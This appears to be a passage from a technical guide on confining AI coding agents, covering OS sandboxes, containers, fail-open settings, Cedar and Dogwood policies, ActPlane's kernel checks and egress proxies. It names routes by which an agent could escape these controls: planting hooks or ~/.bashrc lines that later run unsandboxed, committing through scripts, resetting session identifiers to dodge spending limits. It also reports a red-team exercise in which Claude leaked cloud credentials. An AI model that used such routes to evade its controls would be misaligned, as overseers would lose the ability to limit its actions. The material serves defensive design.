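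In the payments repository, a write to `src` passes both checks, but a write to the developer's SSH keys fails because no SID on the list has permission. To keep `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only, Codex explicitly denies the artificial SID write access to them. A folder that everyone on the computer can write to would presumably remain writable.

The prototype ran commands under the developer's own account, and its network block relied on settings that a program could ignore. Windows Firewall can enforce a block, but it cannot apply a rule to a restricted token. OpenAI therefore created two local user accounts for sandboxed commands, and the firewall blocks network access for one of them. Setup now requires administrator rights. The new accounts cannot read the developer's profile folder by default, so Codex has to give them read permission for it and for several system folders. It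 does this in the background because it can take a long time.

Seatbelt achieves the same result with a generated text file. Claude Code has no native Windows sandbox and needs WSL2, which runs a real Linux kernel on Windows. GitHub supports local sandboxing for Copilot on Windows 11, but only on recent versions with particular updates.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container gives a program and its files their own environment but still runs on the host's kernel. The team decides which host folders to mount in the container and which networks it can use. These limits apply to everything that runs inside the container, including a harness installed there and the commands it starts.

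gVisor adds a layer between the container and the host. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so the contained code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor containers on its servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. Each session gets a temporary file system, and the code never touches the user's computer.

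A virtual machine has its own kernel. In Claude Cowork, the guest machine also has its own file system and process list, and it can access only the host folders that Cowork mounts for it. Anthropic states that two of the six main isolation mechanisms are enforced outside the guest's kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent gained full control of the guest.

| Mechanism | What it isolates | Kernel | Cost in speed | Setup |
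|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Files and network for a process and its children | Shared with the host | Small; some file operations slower | None |
| bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp | Files, network and system calls for a process and its children | Shared with the host | Small; some file operations slower | Packages, sometimes a security profile |
| Codex on Windows | Writes and network for a process and its children | Shared with the host | Setting file permissions can be slow | Administrator rights |
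| Container | Everything inside it | Shared with the host | Starting the container | An image, mounted folders, network rules |
| gVisor container | Everything inside it | Mostly gVisor's own | Starting the container | A container host with gVisor |
| Virtual machine | A complete guest system | Its own | Booting the guest | Virtualisation software, mounted folders |

The speed column uses words instead of numbers because Anthropic and Wiesen give no timings. Anthropic describes the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as minimal and contrasts it with the full boot of Cowork's virtual machine. A payments team that needs a number can time its test suite with the sandbox on and off. Tests that open thousands of small files are most likely to slow down.

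Stronger isolation can also mean more maintenance. Vaughan's comparison of five sandbox products found long delays in applying security updates. A self-hosted version of e2b had not updated its underlying sandbox software for 399 days, and Arrakis had not done so for at least 471. The makers of that software may fix a flaw immediately, but customers remain exposed until the product adopts the fix. Vaughan also reports that gVisor's fixes appeared 165 to 458 days before the flaws received public identifiers, so a team that waits for a public security notice to update could be more than a year late.

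Anthropic says gVisor, seccomp and its virtualisation software have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. A small company is probably better off with a standard mechanism that gets regular updates than with a stronger one that nobody maintains.

### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes. MCP servers, hooks and the agent's file tools run directly on the host. If the payments team adds an MCP server that looks up refunds in the customer database, that server has the developer's full access, including to paths listed in `denyRead`.

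Sandboxed commands can also receive secrets without opening a file, because they inherit the environment variables of the process that started Claude Code, including any credentials. If a developer set the live payment key as an environment variable before starting the session, `npm test` would receive it even though the policy blocks `secrets.env`. The `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, but not a payment provider's key.

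Other products differ in what they sandbox. Copilot's command-line tool puts MCP servers and language servers (helper programs that analyse code) inside the sandbox by default. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that in the code editor VS Code, sandboxing covers shell commands and can cover those servers, while the agent's read, edit and write tools rely on permission checks. GitLab runs a remote agent's entire job inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

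A Claude Code user can also run the entire harness through the runtime, in a container or in a virtual machine. File tools, MCP servers and hooks then have the same limits as shell commands. Anthropic considers the per-command sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

When the runtime wraps the whole process, it has to let Claude Code write to its own configuration folders. An agent could use that access to leave behind a hook or permission rule that takes effect, unsandboxed, the next time somebody starts Claude Code normally. The runtime blocks some of these paths automatically, and Anthropic tells users to deny the others with `denyWrite`.

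Full coverage can also make a product less reliable. Cowork originally ran the agent loop inside its virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the machine, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need to communicate with databases and other programs there. Administrators now have to decide which of those servers to trust.

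### Separate limits for each tool

One sandbox for a whole session has to permit everything any of its tools needs. If the payments agent uses Git to record changes and `gh` to read bug reports, Git, `gh` and the test suite all get the combined permissions.

Nono, an open-source sandbox from nolabs, uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and can give each tool its own sandbox. When the agent calls a controlled tool, a component called a broker starts the tool with separate limits on files, network and credentials. The tool does not inherit the agent's permissions, and according to Help Net Security, its own permissions expire when the call ends. The broker has to run outside the agent's sandbox because a process the agent started directly could never have more access than the agent.

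This extract, shortened from the example in nolabs' *nono*, sets limits for `gh`:

```json
"gh": { "from": { "session": {
  "sandbox": { "fs_read": ["."] },
  "invocation_policy": {
    "default": "deny",
    "allow": [
      { "argv": { "prefix": ["issue", "list"] } },
      { "argv": { "prefix": ["issue", "view"] } }
    ]
  }
} } }
```

`fs_read` lets `gh` read the current folder, and the extract gives it no write access. The `invocation_policy` accepts only commands that list or view issues, GitHub's name for bug reports and requests. The full example also restricts the tool's network requests and keeps the real GitHub token out of the sandbox.

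Rules can depend on which program makes the call. nolabs describes a policy in which Git may start `ssh` to contact a server, but the agent may not start it directly. If one sandbox applied the same rules to the whole session, allowing `ssh` for Git would also allow it for every script the agent writes.

Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and a tool may need a new rule when it gains a feature. The software has not reached version 1.0, so its interfaces may change. nolabs advertises "zero latency" but gives no measurement to support the claim. The payments team would benefit most from separate limits on the few tools that need credentials, while the test suite could stay under the session's general limits.

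### When the sandbox cannot start

The limits apply only if the sandbox starts. It may not start if a developer's Linux laptop doesn't have bubblewrap, or if a container lacks the privileges to create namespaces. The harness then either continues without protection (failing open) or stops (failing closed).

If the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. The payments policy contains `"enabled": true`, but this setting has no effect on a laptop without bubblewrap. The allow rule for `npm test` still applies, so the tests start without a prompt and the dependencies can read `secrets.env`. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` prevents Claude Code from starting without the sandbox.

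GitLab also runs the job without the sandbox when the sandbox is unavailable, and puts a warning in the job log. The job then has no network restrictions either, because the same runtime enforces them. An administrator can make the job fail instead by selecting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". GitLab admits a gap in this check, which only looks for the runtime's `srt` command. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script can give that name to any program, so the setting cannot guarantee isolation for that project.

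If the sandbox fails, Copilot does not run the command. But when a working sandbox blocks a command, the user can approve a retry outside it or turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session. Claude Code has a similar exception, which the payments policy disables with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting.

| Product | If the sandbox cannot start | Setting that makes it stop | Setting that prevents retries outside the sandbox |
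|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Warns and continues | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable: true` | `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` |
| GitLab remote agents | Warns and continues | `require_sandbox` for a group, `requireSandbox` for an instance | None needed, since the whole job runs inside |
| GitHub Copilot | Refuses to run the command | None needed | `sandbox.allowBypass: false` |

GitLab's stated reason for failing open is that it keeps people working. A developer on a laptop may see the warning and install the missing package, but the warning may go unread in an automated job, so failing closed makes more sense there. However, Claude Code's sandbox does not support native Windows, so a company that requires the sandbox on every machine would stop its Windows users from starting Claude Code. Anthropic advises limiting the requirement to macOS and Linux, or having Windows users work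 in WSL2 or a container.

A successful start also doesn't mean that the sandbox has loaded the team's settings. If the default settings file is missing, Anthropic's sandbox runtime starts with strict built-in limits. It refuses to start only if the file exists but is empty, unreadable or invalid. The payments team's test with a dummy secret is therefore worth running on each kind of machine the team uses.

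### Permitted damage and unhelpful errors

These limits do not stop an agent from making harmful changes inside the workspace. If the payments agent edits the code to round every refund up by a cent, the kernel allows the edit because the file is in `src`.

Code written inside the sandbox may also run outside it later. For example, an agent might add a faulty cleanup command to the project's build script. The sandbox limits the harm when the agent runs the script, but the next developer to build the project runs the same command with full access to their own files. Anthropic advises reviewing every writable path after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything the session created.

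Narrower write permissions help a little. Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This protects against accidental deletion, but the agent can still overwrite a file with something useless.

When the kernel refuses an action, it typically returns a short error such as "permission denied", without the rule behind it or a permitted alternative. The same message appears when a file belongs to another user, so the error doesn't show whether the model should choose another folder, request access or stop. Copilot tries to distinguish these cases for the user, and offers a retry with broader access only when the sandbox is the likely cause. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends checking which path or destination the command needs and granting access to that, rather than running the command outside the sandbox.

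GitLab's sandbox for its own agents originally allowed writes only in the working directory and one subfolder of `/tmp`, the usual place for temporary files. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* explains that language models tend to use `/tmp` for temporary work, such as downloading a repository to inspect it. When the sandbox blocked this, agents resorted to fragile alternatives, such as cloning the repository into the working directory. In the payments project, this could leave a stray copy of a library in the bug fix. The proposed fix let agents write to `/tmp` and moved the sandbox's settings file to a folder they cannot change.

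## Rules about actions and their order

The sandbox settings described so far limit resources, such as the folders that the payments agent's commands can write to. Teams also have rules about actions, and these often depend on what the agent did earlier, as in "commit only after the tests pass." A commit saves a set of changes in Git's history, and the kernel handles it as a series of writes to the `.git` folder. The kernel can allow or refuse those writes, but a list of writable folders cannot make that decision depend on whether the tests passed.

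"Spend at most $100 a day" raises a similar problem. If the agent issues $20 refunds, the first five in one day are fine and the sixth breaks the rule, although all six requests look alike. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a policy engine for agents, says more generally in *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) that a tool call can be safe by itself and harmful after certain other calls. The payments agent may need to read a file of customer records and to contact an outside server, but contacting the server is much riskier once the agent has read the file.

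### Rules that projects already write

Many software projects give agents rules like these in instruction files, text files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that the harness adds to the context. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined these files in 64 popular public repositories. They extracted 2,116 statements and classed 1,361 as policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set conditions on the agent's actions. They then sorted the policies by what a program would have to observe to check them.

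| What a check has to observe | Example | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or style of communication | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of a file | Prefer one JavaScript keyword to another | 38% |
| One command, file access or connection | Never push to the main branch | 29% |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | Run the full test suite before committing | 16% |

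Software outside the model can observe the behaviour in the last three rows, which make up 83% of the policies. Policies that span several events are a minority, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

Most of the observable policies (73.6%) cannot be copied directly into a settings file because they depend on context that the sentence leaves out. Usually the missing context is knowledge of the project. For example, "the full test suite" means `npm test` in the payments repository and something else in another one. Other policies, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval, depend on the current task. Among the policies that span several events, 95% need project or task context. A security department therefore can't write a single rule about tests and commits and apply it to every repository in the company.

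Language models extracted and sorted the statements in this study, and human reviewers confirmed the labels on a sample of 100. Zheng and colleagues favoured AI-agent projects created after 2025. A payments company may well have more rules about money and customer data than these repositories.

### Rules about a single request

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, an AWS product that sits between an agent and its remote tools, checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar. These two are shortened from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

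```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

`principal` is whoever makes the request, `action` is the tool, and `resource` is what the request concerns. `context.input` contains the arguments the model supplied. The first rule permits refunds below $500, and the second forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, whatever their order in the file, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

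Both conditions rely on values the model supplies. If the agent misreads the date of an order, Cedar checks the wrong date and may permit a late refund. Rules can also use facts that don't come from the model. In another AWS example, the customer's tier comes from a login token, so a mistake by the model cannot change it.

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so the same request always gets the same answer. This makes the rules simple enough to convert into mathematical formulas, which Cedar Analysis uses to check every possible request at once. No set of test cases could do this. Cedar Analysis can find a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", or a `forbid` on refunds under $500 that cancels a `permit` for refunds under $100.

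Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An edit then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, which a reviewer could easily miss.

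*Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents AgentSpec, whose rules can do more than permit or forbid an action. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and the enforcement. For instance, when an agent starts a financial transaction, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a threshold and require the user's confirmation if it does. The enforcement can also be a review by a language model, but that is a weaker safeguard because the reviewing model can be wrong too.

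Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues published in 2025, also restricts an agent's privileges when it makes a tool call. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier tests of Progent and AgentSpec measured how much the two systems reduced successful prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark. Those tests didn't check whether the rules still hold when an agent causes the same effect through a script.

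Like the permission rules in Claude Code, checks on tool calls do not cover what a program does after it starts. Prempti is a tool that checks coding agents' tool calls against rules. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) acknowledges that the tool has this limit and presents it as a complement to a sandbox.

Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes how to apply Cedar to those later steps too. The agent writes its script in Rhai, a small language with no direct access to the operating system. Whenever the script tries to open a file or contact a server, AWS's runtime checks the Cedar policy first. This works only for Rhai scripts, so it suits jobs such as reading logs or restarting a service better than running the payments project's JavaScript tests.

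### Rules that depend on earlier actions

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's history. The policy engine records tool calls and their results. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood uses this record to check whether a condition holds and passes the answer to Cedar as another fact about the request.

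The following rule adapts a pattern from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* to the payments repository. It assumes that the agent has separate tools for editing files, running tests and committing.

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Repo___commit",  // the call to decide on
  resource
)
when temporal {
  // no edit has been requested ...
  !AgentCore::Action::"Repo___edit_file"::request{
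    eventResource: resource }
  // ... since a test run in the last hour ...
  since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Repo___run_tests"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.passed: true                          // ... that passed
  }
};
```

| What the agent does | Decision on the commit |
|---|---|
| Commits without running the tests | Refused |
| Runs the tests, which pass, then commits | Allowed |
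| Runs the tests, which pass, edits a file, then commits | Refused |
| Runs the tests again after the edit, they pass, then commits | Allowed |

The team also has to permit edits and test runs, because Dogwood keeps Cedar's default of denying any action that isn't explicitly permitted. Dogwood records a refused call as an error, so a refused test run cannot satisfy this rule.

A `request` event records an authorised attempt, and a `response` event records that the tool returned successfully. In this rule, an edit counts as soon as the agent requests it, but a test run counts only once it has finished. The line `output.passed: true` is also necessary, because a testing tool can run successfully and still report failed tests.

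A spending limit can fail if its rule adds up responses instead of requests. InfoQ repeats AWS's example of an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up responses, all three go through, because no transfer has finished and the total is still zero. The engine refuses the third if the rule adds up requests. Agents often make several tool calls at once, so a rule can pass tests that make one call at a time and still fail in use.

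AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that on AgentCore, a rule can cover only actions in the current session, going back at most 24 hours. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that limits based on session history do not constrain a caller who controls the identifier. If the payments agent runs in five sessions, it could spend up to $500 under a limit of "at most $100 a day". For a firm daily maximum, the company needs a cap in the payment service itself that counts spending across all sessions.

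Changing a temporal policy also ends the open sessions, because their history no longer matches the rules. An agent that is mid-task must then start a new session, and a test run from the old session no longer counts.

Dogwood also lacks some of Cedar's advantages. Evaluating a rule can take longer as the history grows, and Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. The payments team could keep its single-request rules in plain Cedar, where the analysis tools still work, and use Dogwood only for the few rules that need a history. AWS says the open-source interpreter is for trying out the language and shouldn't make authorisation decisions in production.

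### Strands Box

AgentCore checks calls to remote tools, but a coding agent does much of its work on the developer's computer. AWS released Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that applies Dogwood rules there, as a developer preview in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes how it combines the kernel's restrictions with a policy engine. It uses Seatbelt to confine the agent, and the agent's actions reach the outside through four checkpoints:

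- a shell interpreter, which runs the agent's commands
- a Python interpreter, which runs its Python code
- a broker, which passes on calls to MCP servers
- a gateway, which handles network traffic and also keeps real API keys out of the agent's hands

Each checkpoint sends its requests to the same policy engine, which again denies by default. All four write to one event history, so a rule can connect actions the agent took with different tools. For example, the payments team could block outgoing web requests once the agent has read anything in the folder of customer exports, whether it used a shell command or Python.

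When the engine blocks an action, it can return the reason to the agent. In AWS's demonstration, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post at most three messages to Slack in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it should wait. If the error were only "permission denied", the agent could just as easily try another channel.

But the history omits reads and writes to files that a developer grants to the agent directly in a configuration file called `box.toml`. The operating system controls access to those files, so these reads and writes never reach the policy engine. If the payments team grants the exports folder this way, the agent can read a customer file without triggering the block on web requests. Files that a rule depends on have to stay off the direct list, so that the agent reaches them through an interpreter. The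 payments tests run in a JavaScript runtime, so the team would presumably have to grant the source folder directly, and the tests' reads would not enter the history.

The interpreters are also a risk, because if the shell interpreter parses a command incorrectly, the engine may approve something other than what runs. Brooker, who wrote AWS's companion post on the design, acknowledges that Strands Box requires trusting more code than other approaches do, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy. His team wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. Using Seatbelt alone involves less new code but can't enforce the rule about customer files. Strands Box currently requires a Mac with an Apple processor, and AWS plans to support Linux.

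### How ActPlane checks a commit

ActPlane, a system from Zheng and colleagues, puts the policy engine inside the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a kernel feature that runs small programs when events occur, such as a process starting or a file changing. Because the checks run in the kernel, they apply to commits made inside a script as well as those the agent requests directly.

A rule names a source, such as a process or file, and a target operation, such as starting a program or opening a connection. It also names an effect. `notify` lets the operation continue and sends the agent a message, `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and `kill` ends the process that attempted it. A rule can add a condition about earlier events and a reason for the agent to read. This version of one of the paper's examples uses the payments project's commands:

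```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
           since write "src/**"
  because "Run npm test before committing."
```

The first line gives the label `AGENT` to the Claude Code process. Processes that it starts inherit the label. `exits 0` means that the tests finished without reporting a failure, since programs conventionally return zero when they succeed. The engine handles a session on the refund bug as follows:

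| Event | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent edits a file in `src` | Commits are closed |
| `npm test` runs and exits with 1 | Still closed, because a test failed |
| The agent corrects the file | Still closed |
| `npm test` runs and exits with 0 | Commits are open |
| The agent changes a comment in the same file | Closed again, because the file is newer than the tests |
| A script that the agent wrote starts `git commit` | The engine ends the Git process and returns the reason |
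| `npm test` runs again and exits with 0 | Commits are open |
| The agent runs `git commit` | The commit succeeds |

A check on tool calls would miss the commit in the sixth row, because the agent asked only to run a script and the script made the commit. The rule also makes the agent rerun the whole test suite even when it has changed only a comment. In a project with slow tests, the team might choose `notify` and accept an occasional untested commit.

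The same labels can track data. A process that reads a secrets file can acquire a label, which passes to the files it writes and the processes it starts. Another rule can then block network connections from any process with that label. The engine tracks whole files and processes, not individual values, so a process keeps the label even if everything it sends is harmless. In a long session, more and more processes may become restricted.

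ActPlane lets agents write some of their own rules, but it doesn't let them weaken the company's. Each group of processes belongs to a domain, and a domain's policy consists of everything in its parent's policy plus its own additions:

policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

ActPlane combines restrictions, so each addition can only reduce what the agent may do, whereas combining lists of allowed folders in Claude Code gives the agent more access with each addition. If the payments agent started a sub-agent (a second agent for part of the task) and confined it to `src/refunds`, the sub-agent would still have to run the tests before committing. A checker in the kernel rejects any change that would remove or alter an inherited rule, and any new label that would satisfy an exception in one.

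Rules that ActPlane loads before the agent starts still protect against violations even if a prompt injection takes over the agent. Rules that the agent writes later help only while it is trying to comply, since a compromised agent could leave them out. The company's rules also have gaps. ActPlane does not inspect file contents, and a rule that names `git` doesn't cover another program that does the same job.

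### How well ActPlane worked

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules drawn from 15 of the repositories. For each rule, a language model wrote five traces, which are records of an agent at work. Two traces followed the rule, though some of these looked like violations. The other three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that appeared harmless. An agent then continued each of the 190 traces for up to five steps under each of five systems, including ActPlane and FIDES, which tracks the flow of data between tool calls.

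| System | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved, of 114 | False positives, of 76 compliant traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns for tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| A language model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A violation counted as resolved if the system intervened and the agent became aware of the problem and could try to comply. ActPlane's lead came from the two indirect kinds of violation, while the systems performed about equally well on direct ones. Two-thirds of the benchmark's violations were indirect, so a team whose agent mostly breaks rules through ordinary tool calls would see a smaller benefit.

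ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations with or without explanations. After a detection, the agent moved towards compliance in 97.7% of cases when it received a reason, and in 31.4% when it received only a generic refusal. A reason can show the agent what to do next, such as running `npm test` first.

There were also more false positives with explanations (18) than without (1). Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. Removing the explanations probably hides many of these mistakes without making the rules narrower. A `notify` rule without a message has no effect that the agent can notice, so it can't distract an agent that is already complying. The 18 cases are nearly a quarter of the compliant traces, though Zheng and colleagues chose those traces to be difficult. A false positive from a `notify` rule usually leads to an unnecessary test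 run, while one from a `kill` rule may interrupt a task.

The scoring somewhat favours explanations. Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and a language model judged the results. Its instructions were to count a visible warning about a violation as a success even if the agent never finished the task, so the 86 resolved violations include cases in which the agent knew about the problem but may not have fixed it. People reviewed the judgements the model had flagged as uncertain, plus 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with all of them. This supports the consistency of the judging but not the choice of criterion. A repeat with a different model as agent and judge gave a similar figure, 77.4%.

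On complete coding tasks, the gains were smaller. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on the 21 tasks with suitable rules in OctoBench, a 217-task benchmark by other researchers. ActPlane raised the score for meeting the user's requests by 9.9 percentage points compared with no enforcement. The compliance score rose by only 2.8 points, which is surprising for a system designed to improve compliance. With only 21 tasks, neither figure is very precise.

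OpenAgentSafety, another outside benchmark, has 361 workplace tasks that instruct an agent to do something with an unsafe side effect, such as wiping a system's configuration. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. With ActPlane, it did so in 28 of those 106. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

For each task, a language model read the task description and wrote the rules before the agent started. The benchmark's descriptions often name the dangerous file or command, so the model can write a rule forbidding it. But the payments team's request to fix a rounding error does not suggest that the agent might later look for a live key. ActPlane would probably prevent fewer unsafe actions when they result from the agent's own mistakes, unless the company had already written a general rule against them.

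The 28 failures included harmful messages, unsafe file contents and changes to a database inside another service, none of which ActPlane monitors. A refund to the wrong customer would be similar, since it appears to the kernel only as a network connection to the payment provider. A Cedar or Dogwood rule at the refund tool can at least check the amount and the account.

The engine slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Building the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, took up to 8.4% longer with 100 rules. With 100 rules, opening a file took about 13 microseconds instead of 0.6, so a test suite that opens 10,000 files would take roughly an eighth of a second longer. No rule fired during these measurements, so they leave out the time an agent loses responding to a refusal, which could easily be longer.

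### Letting a model write the rules

Dogwood rules are hard to read, and even a short ActPlane rule takes some thought. AWS and Zheng and colleagues both suggest having language models write the rules. Models are faster, and an agent that has read the payments repository can tell that "the test suite" means `npm test`. Most of the policies in the repository study left out this kind of context.

Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent translate all 607 policies that ActPlane can enforce into rules, for $0.028 each, or about $17 in total. They estimate that an engineer would cost about $11 per rule. The agent took 34 minutes, and every rule compiled, though two needed a second attempt.

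A rule that compiles can still be wrong, as the trace benchmark showed. It may be so narrow that it misses violations or so broad that it interferes with permitted work. Suppose a model translates "run the tests before committing" into a rule whose pattern covers `src` but not the folder of database scripts. Someone who reads the rule quickly will probably approve it, and the agent can still commit untested changes to those scripts.

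Zheng and colleagues gave the translating model the 28 violations that its rules had failed to resolve and let it revise the rules once. The new rules resolved 26 of the 28, but the model had revised them using these same cases, so the result doesn't show how they would handle new ones. The paper also doesn't report how many false positives the revised rules produced, and making a rule broader could easily have increased that number.

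Ambiguity in the original sentence causes other errors. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that splits a document into separate rules, sets aside those it can't express, translates the rest and checks that the results are valid. In its example, a limit of three transfers an hour could apply to each caller or to each account. Dogwood can express both, so a model has to choose if the rule doesn't specify which. Under the guidance, a rule should state the time window, the exact threshold, and whether a failed attempt counts.

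Some rules cannot be translated. Dogwood cannot refuse transfers on public holidays because it has no holiday calendar, and it cannot remove a customer's identity number from a message because it can only permit or refuse actions. An instruction to act in the customer's best interest contains no condition that an engine could check. AWS's service sets such rules aside before translation, since a model might otherwise produce a valid rule that enforces something different. It returns each finished rule with the original sentence so that a person can compare them, because validation cannot confirm that the rule matches what the author meant.

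AWS has since added more checks to this process. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service in which a model drafts rules from a company's procedures and records of past tool calls. The service then uses automated reasoning to check for conflicts and for routes to resources that the agent should not reach. Before anyone accepts a change, the service shows which recorded calls the change would have blocked. It can deploy the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box.

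The preview of blocked calls is probably the most useful part for a small team. A developer who could not follow a Dogwood formula would still notice if a new rule blocked forty ordinary commits from last week. The preview is less useful for finding rules that are too narrow, because the records may not contain the violation the rule is meant to stop. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports AWS's caveat that the mathematical proofs cover only the rules and the system that the company has modelled.

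The payments team can do much of this without Greenlight. A model can draft the rule about tests and commits, and a developer can compare it with the original sentence and try the sequences in the two tables above. AgentCore has a log-only mode, which records a rule's decisions without enforcing them, and in ActPlane the team could start with `notify`. After a week or two of ordinary work, the records will show how often the rule would have stopped a legitimate commit. The team should still attempt a few forbidden commits on purpose, including one from a script, because if the agent never attempts one, the records won't show whether the rule detects them.

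## Network limits and credentials

The payments policy lets shell commands contact only one server, the package registry at `registry.npmjs.org`. An egress proxy enforces this limit. All outgoing traffic must pass through this server, which sits outside the sandbox and checks each destination against a list of permitted ones (the allowlist).

### From a command to the registry

Suppose the agent runs `npm install` on a Linux laptop with Claude Code's sandbox turned on:

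1. npm tries to contact the registry. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, and its only exit is a Unix domain socket that leads to the proxy.
2. The proxy reads the hostname, `registry.npmjs.org`, and finds it on the allowlist.
3. The proxy forwards the request, and npm downloads the library.
4. The library's install script tries to fetch another file from a server that is not on the list. Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it.
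5. If the developer agrees, the proxy forwards the request. Otherwise the script gets an error.

According to Anthropic, agreeing also adds the server to the allowed list, so a hurried click in step 5 affects later commands. A company can prevent this with the managed setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which makes Claude Code block unlisted servers without asking the user.

A setting normally directs programs to a proxy, but a program can ignore it. In Claude Code's sandbox, a program that does so can't connect, because there is no other route. Lens' *Sandbox Isolation* instead describes kernel rules that redirect every connection to the proxy, even those from tools with no proxy support.

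In Codex, the proxy is a separate feature that is off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that setting `network_access = true` without enabling `network_proxy` gives commands unrestricted internet access. Enabling only the proxy gives them no access.

Developers can easily mistake a proxy refusal for another fault. The University of Cambridge's *Using Docker sbx for Claude Code* gives an example in which Docker's sandbox blocks a download from the university's own code server. Checking the password would not help, because the request never left the sandbox. The developer has to allow the server by running a command in a second terminal on the host. The agent has no access to that command, so it cannot widen its own network policy even if the developer asks it to. For Copilot's cloud agent, GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) says a blocked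 request produces a warning on the agent's proposed change, where a reviewer will probably see it.

Some sandboxes also check which program is making the request. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, each network rule lists the programs that may use it, and OpenShell gets the program's identity from the kernel. The payments team could let Git contact the code server while refusing the same connection to other programs. This check would help less with the registry, because npm runs in the same JavaScript runtime as the tests.

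### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Claude Code's broad read access is tolerable only because the network limit leaves a command that reads the developer's SSH keys few places to send them. The file limits also protect the network limit. If commands could write to `~/.bashrc`, the agent could add a line that runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's own network connection, the next time the developer opens a terminal. Anthropic therefore tells users to check that each new writable path, allowed domain or excluded command doesn't undo a file or network restriction.

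In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had little reason to refuse. Anthropic concludes that only file and network limits would have prevented this. The prompt was designed to succeed, so the 24 runs are weak evidence of how often agents leak credentials in ordinary work.

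### Checking the hostname or reading the whole request

Most web traffic is encrypted with the TLS protocol. A proxy that doesn't decrypt this traffic can identify the host a program requests, but not what the program does there. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. An inspecting proxy decrypts each request, applies its rules, then re-encrypts the request and sends it on.

| What the rule depends on | Hostname check | Full inspection |
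|---|---|---|
| Domain | Yes, but the proxy relies on the name that the program gives | Yes |
| Method, such as reading or sending | No | Yes |
| Path, meaning the part of the service | No | Yes |
| Content | No | Partly, since a scan can miss data in an unexpected form |

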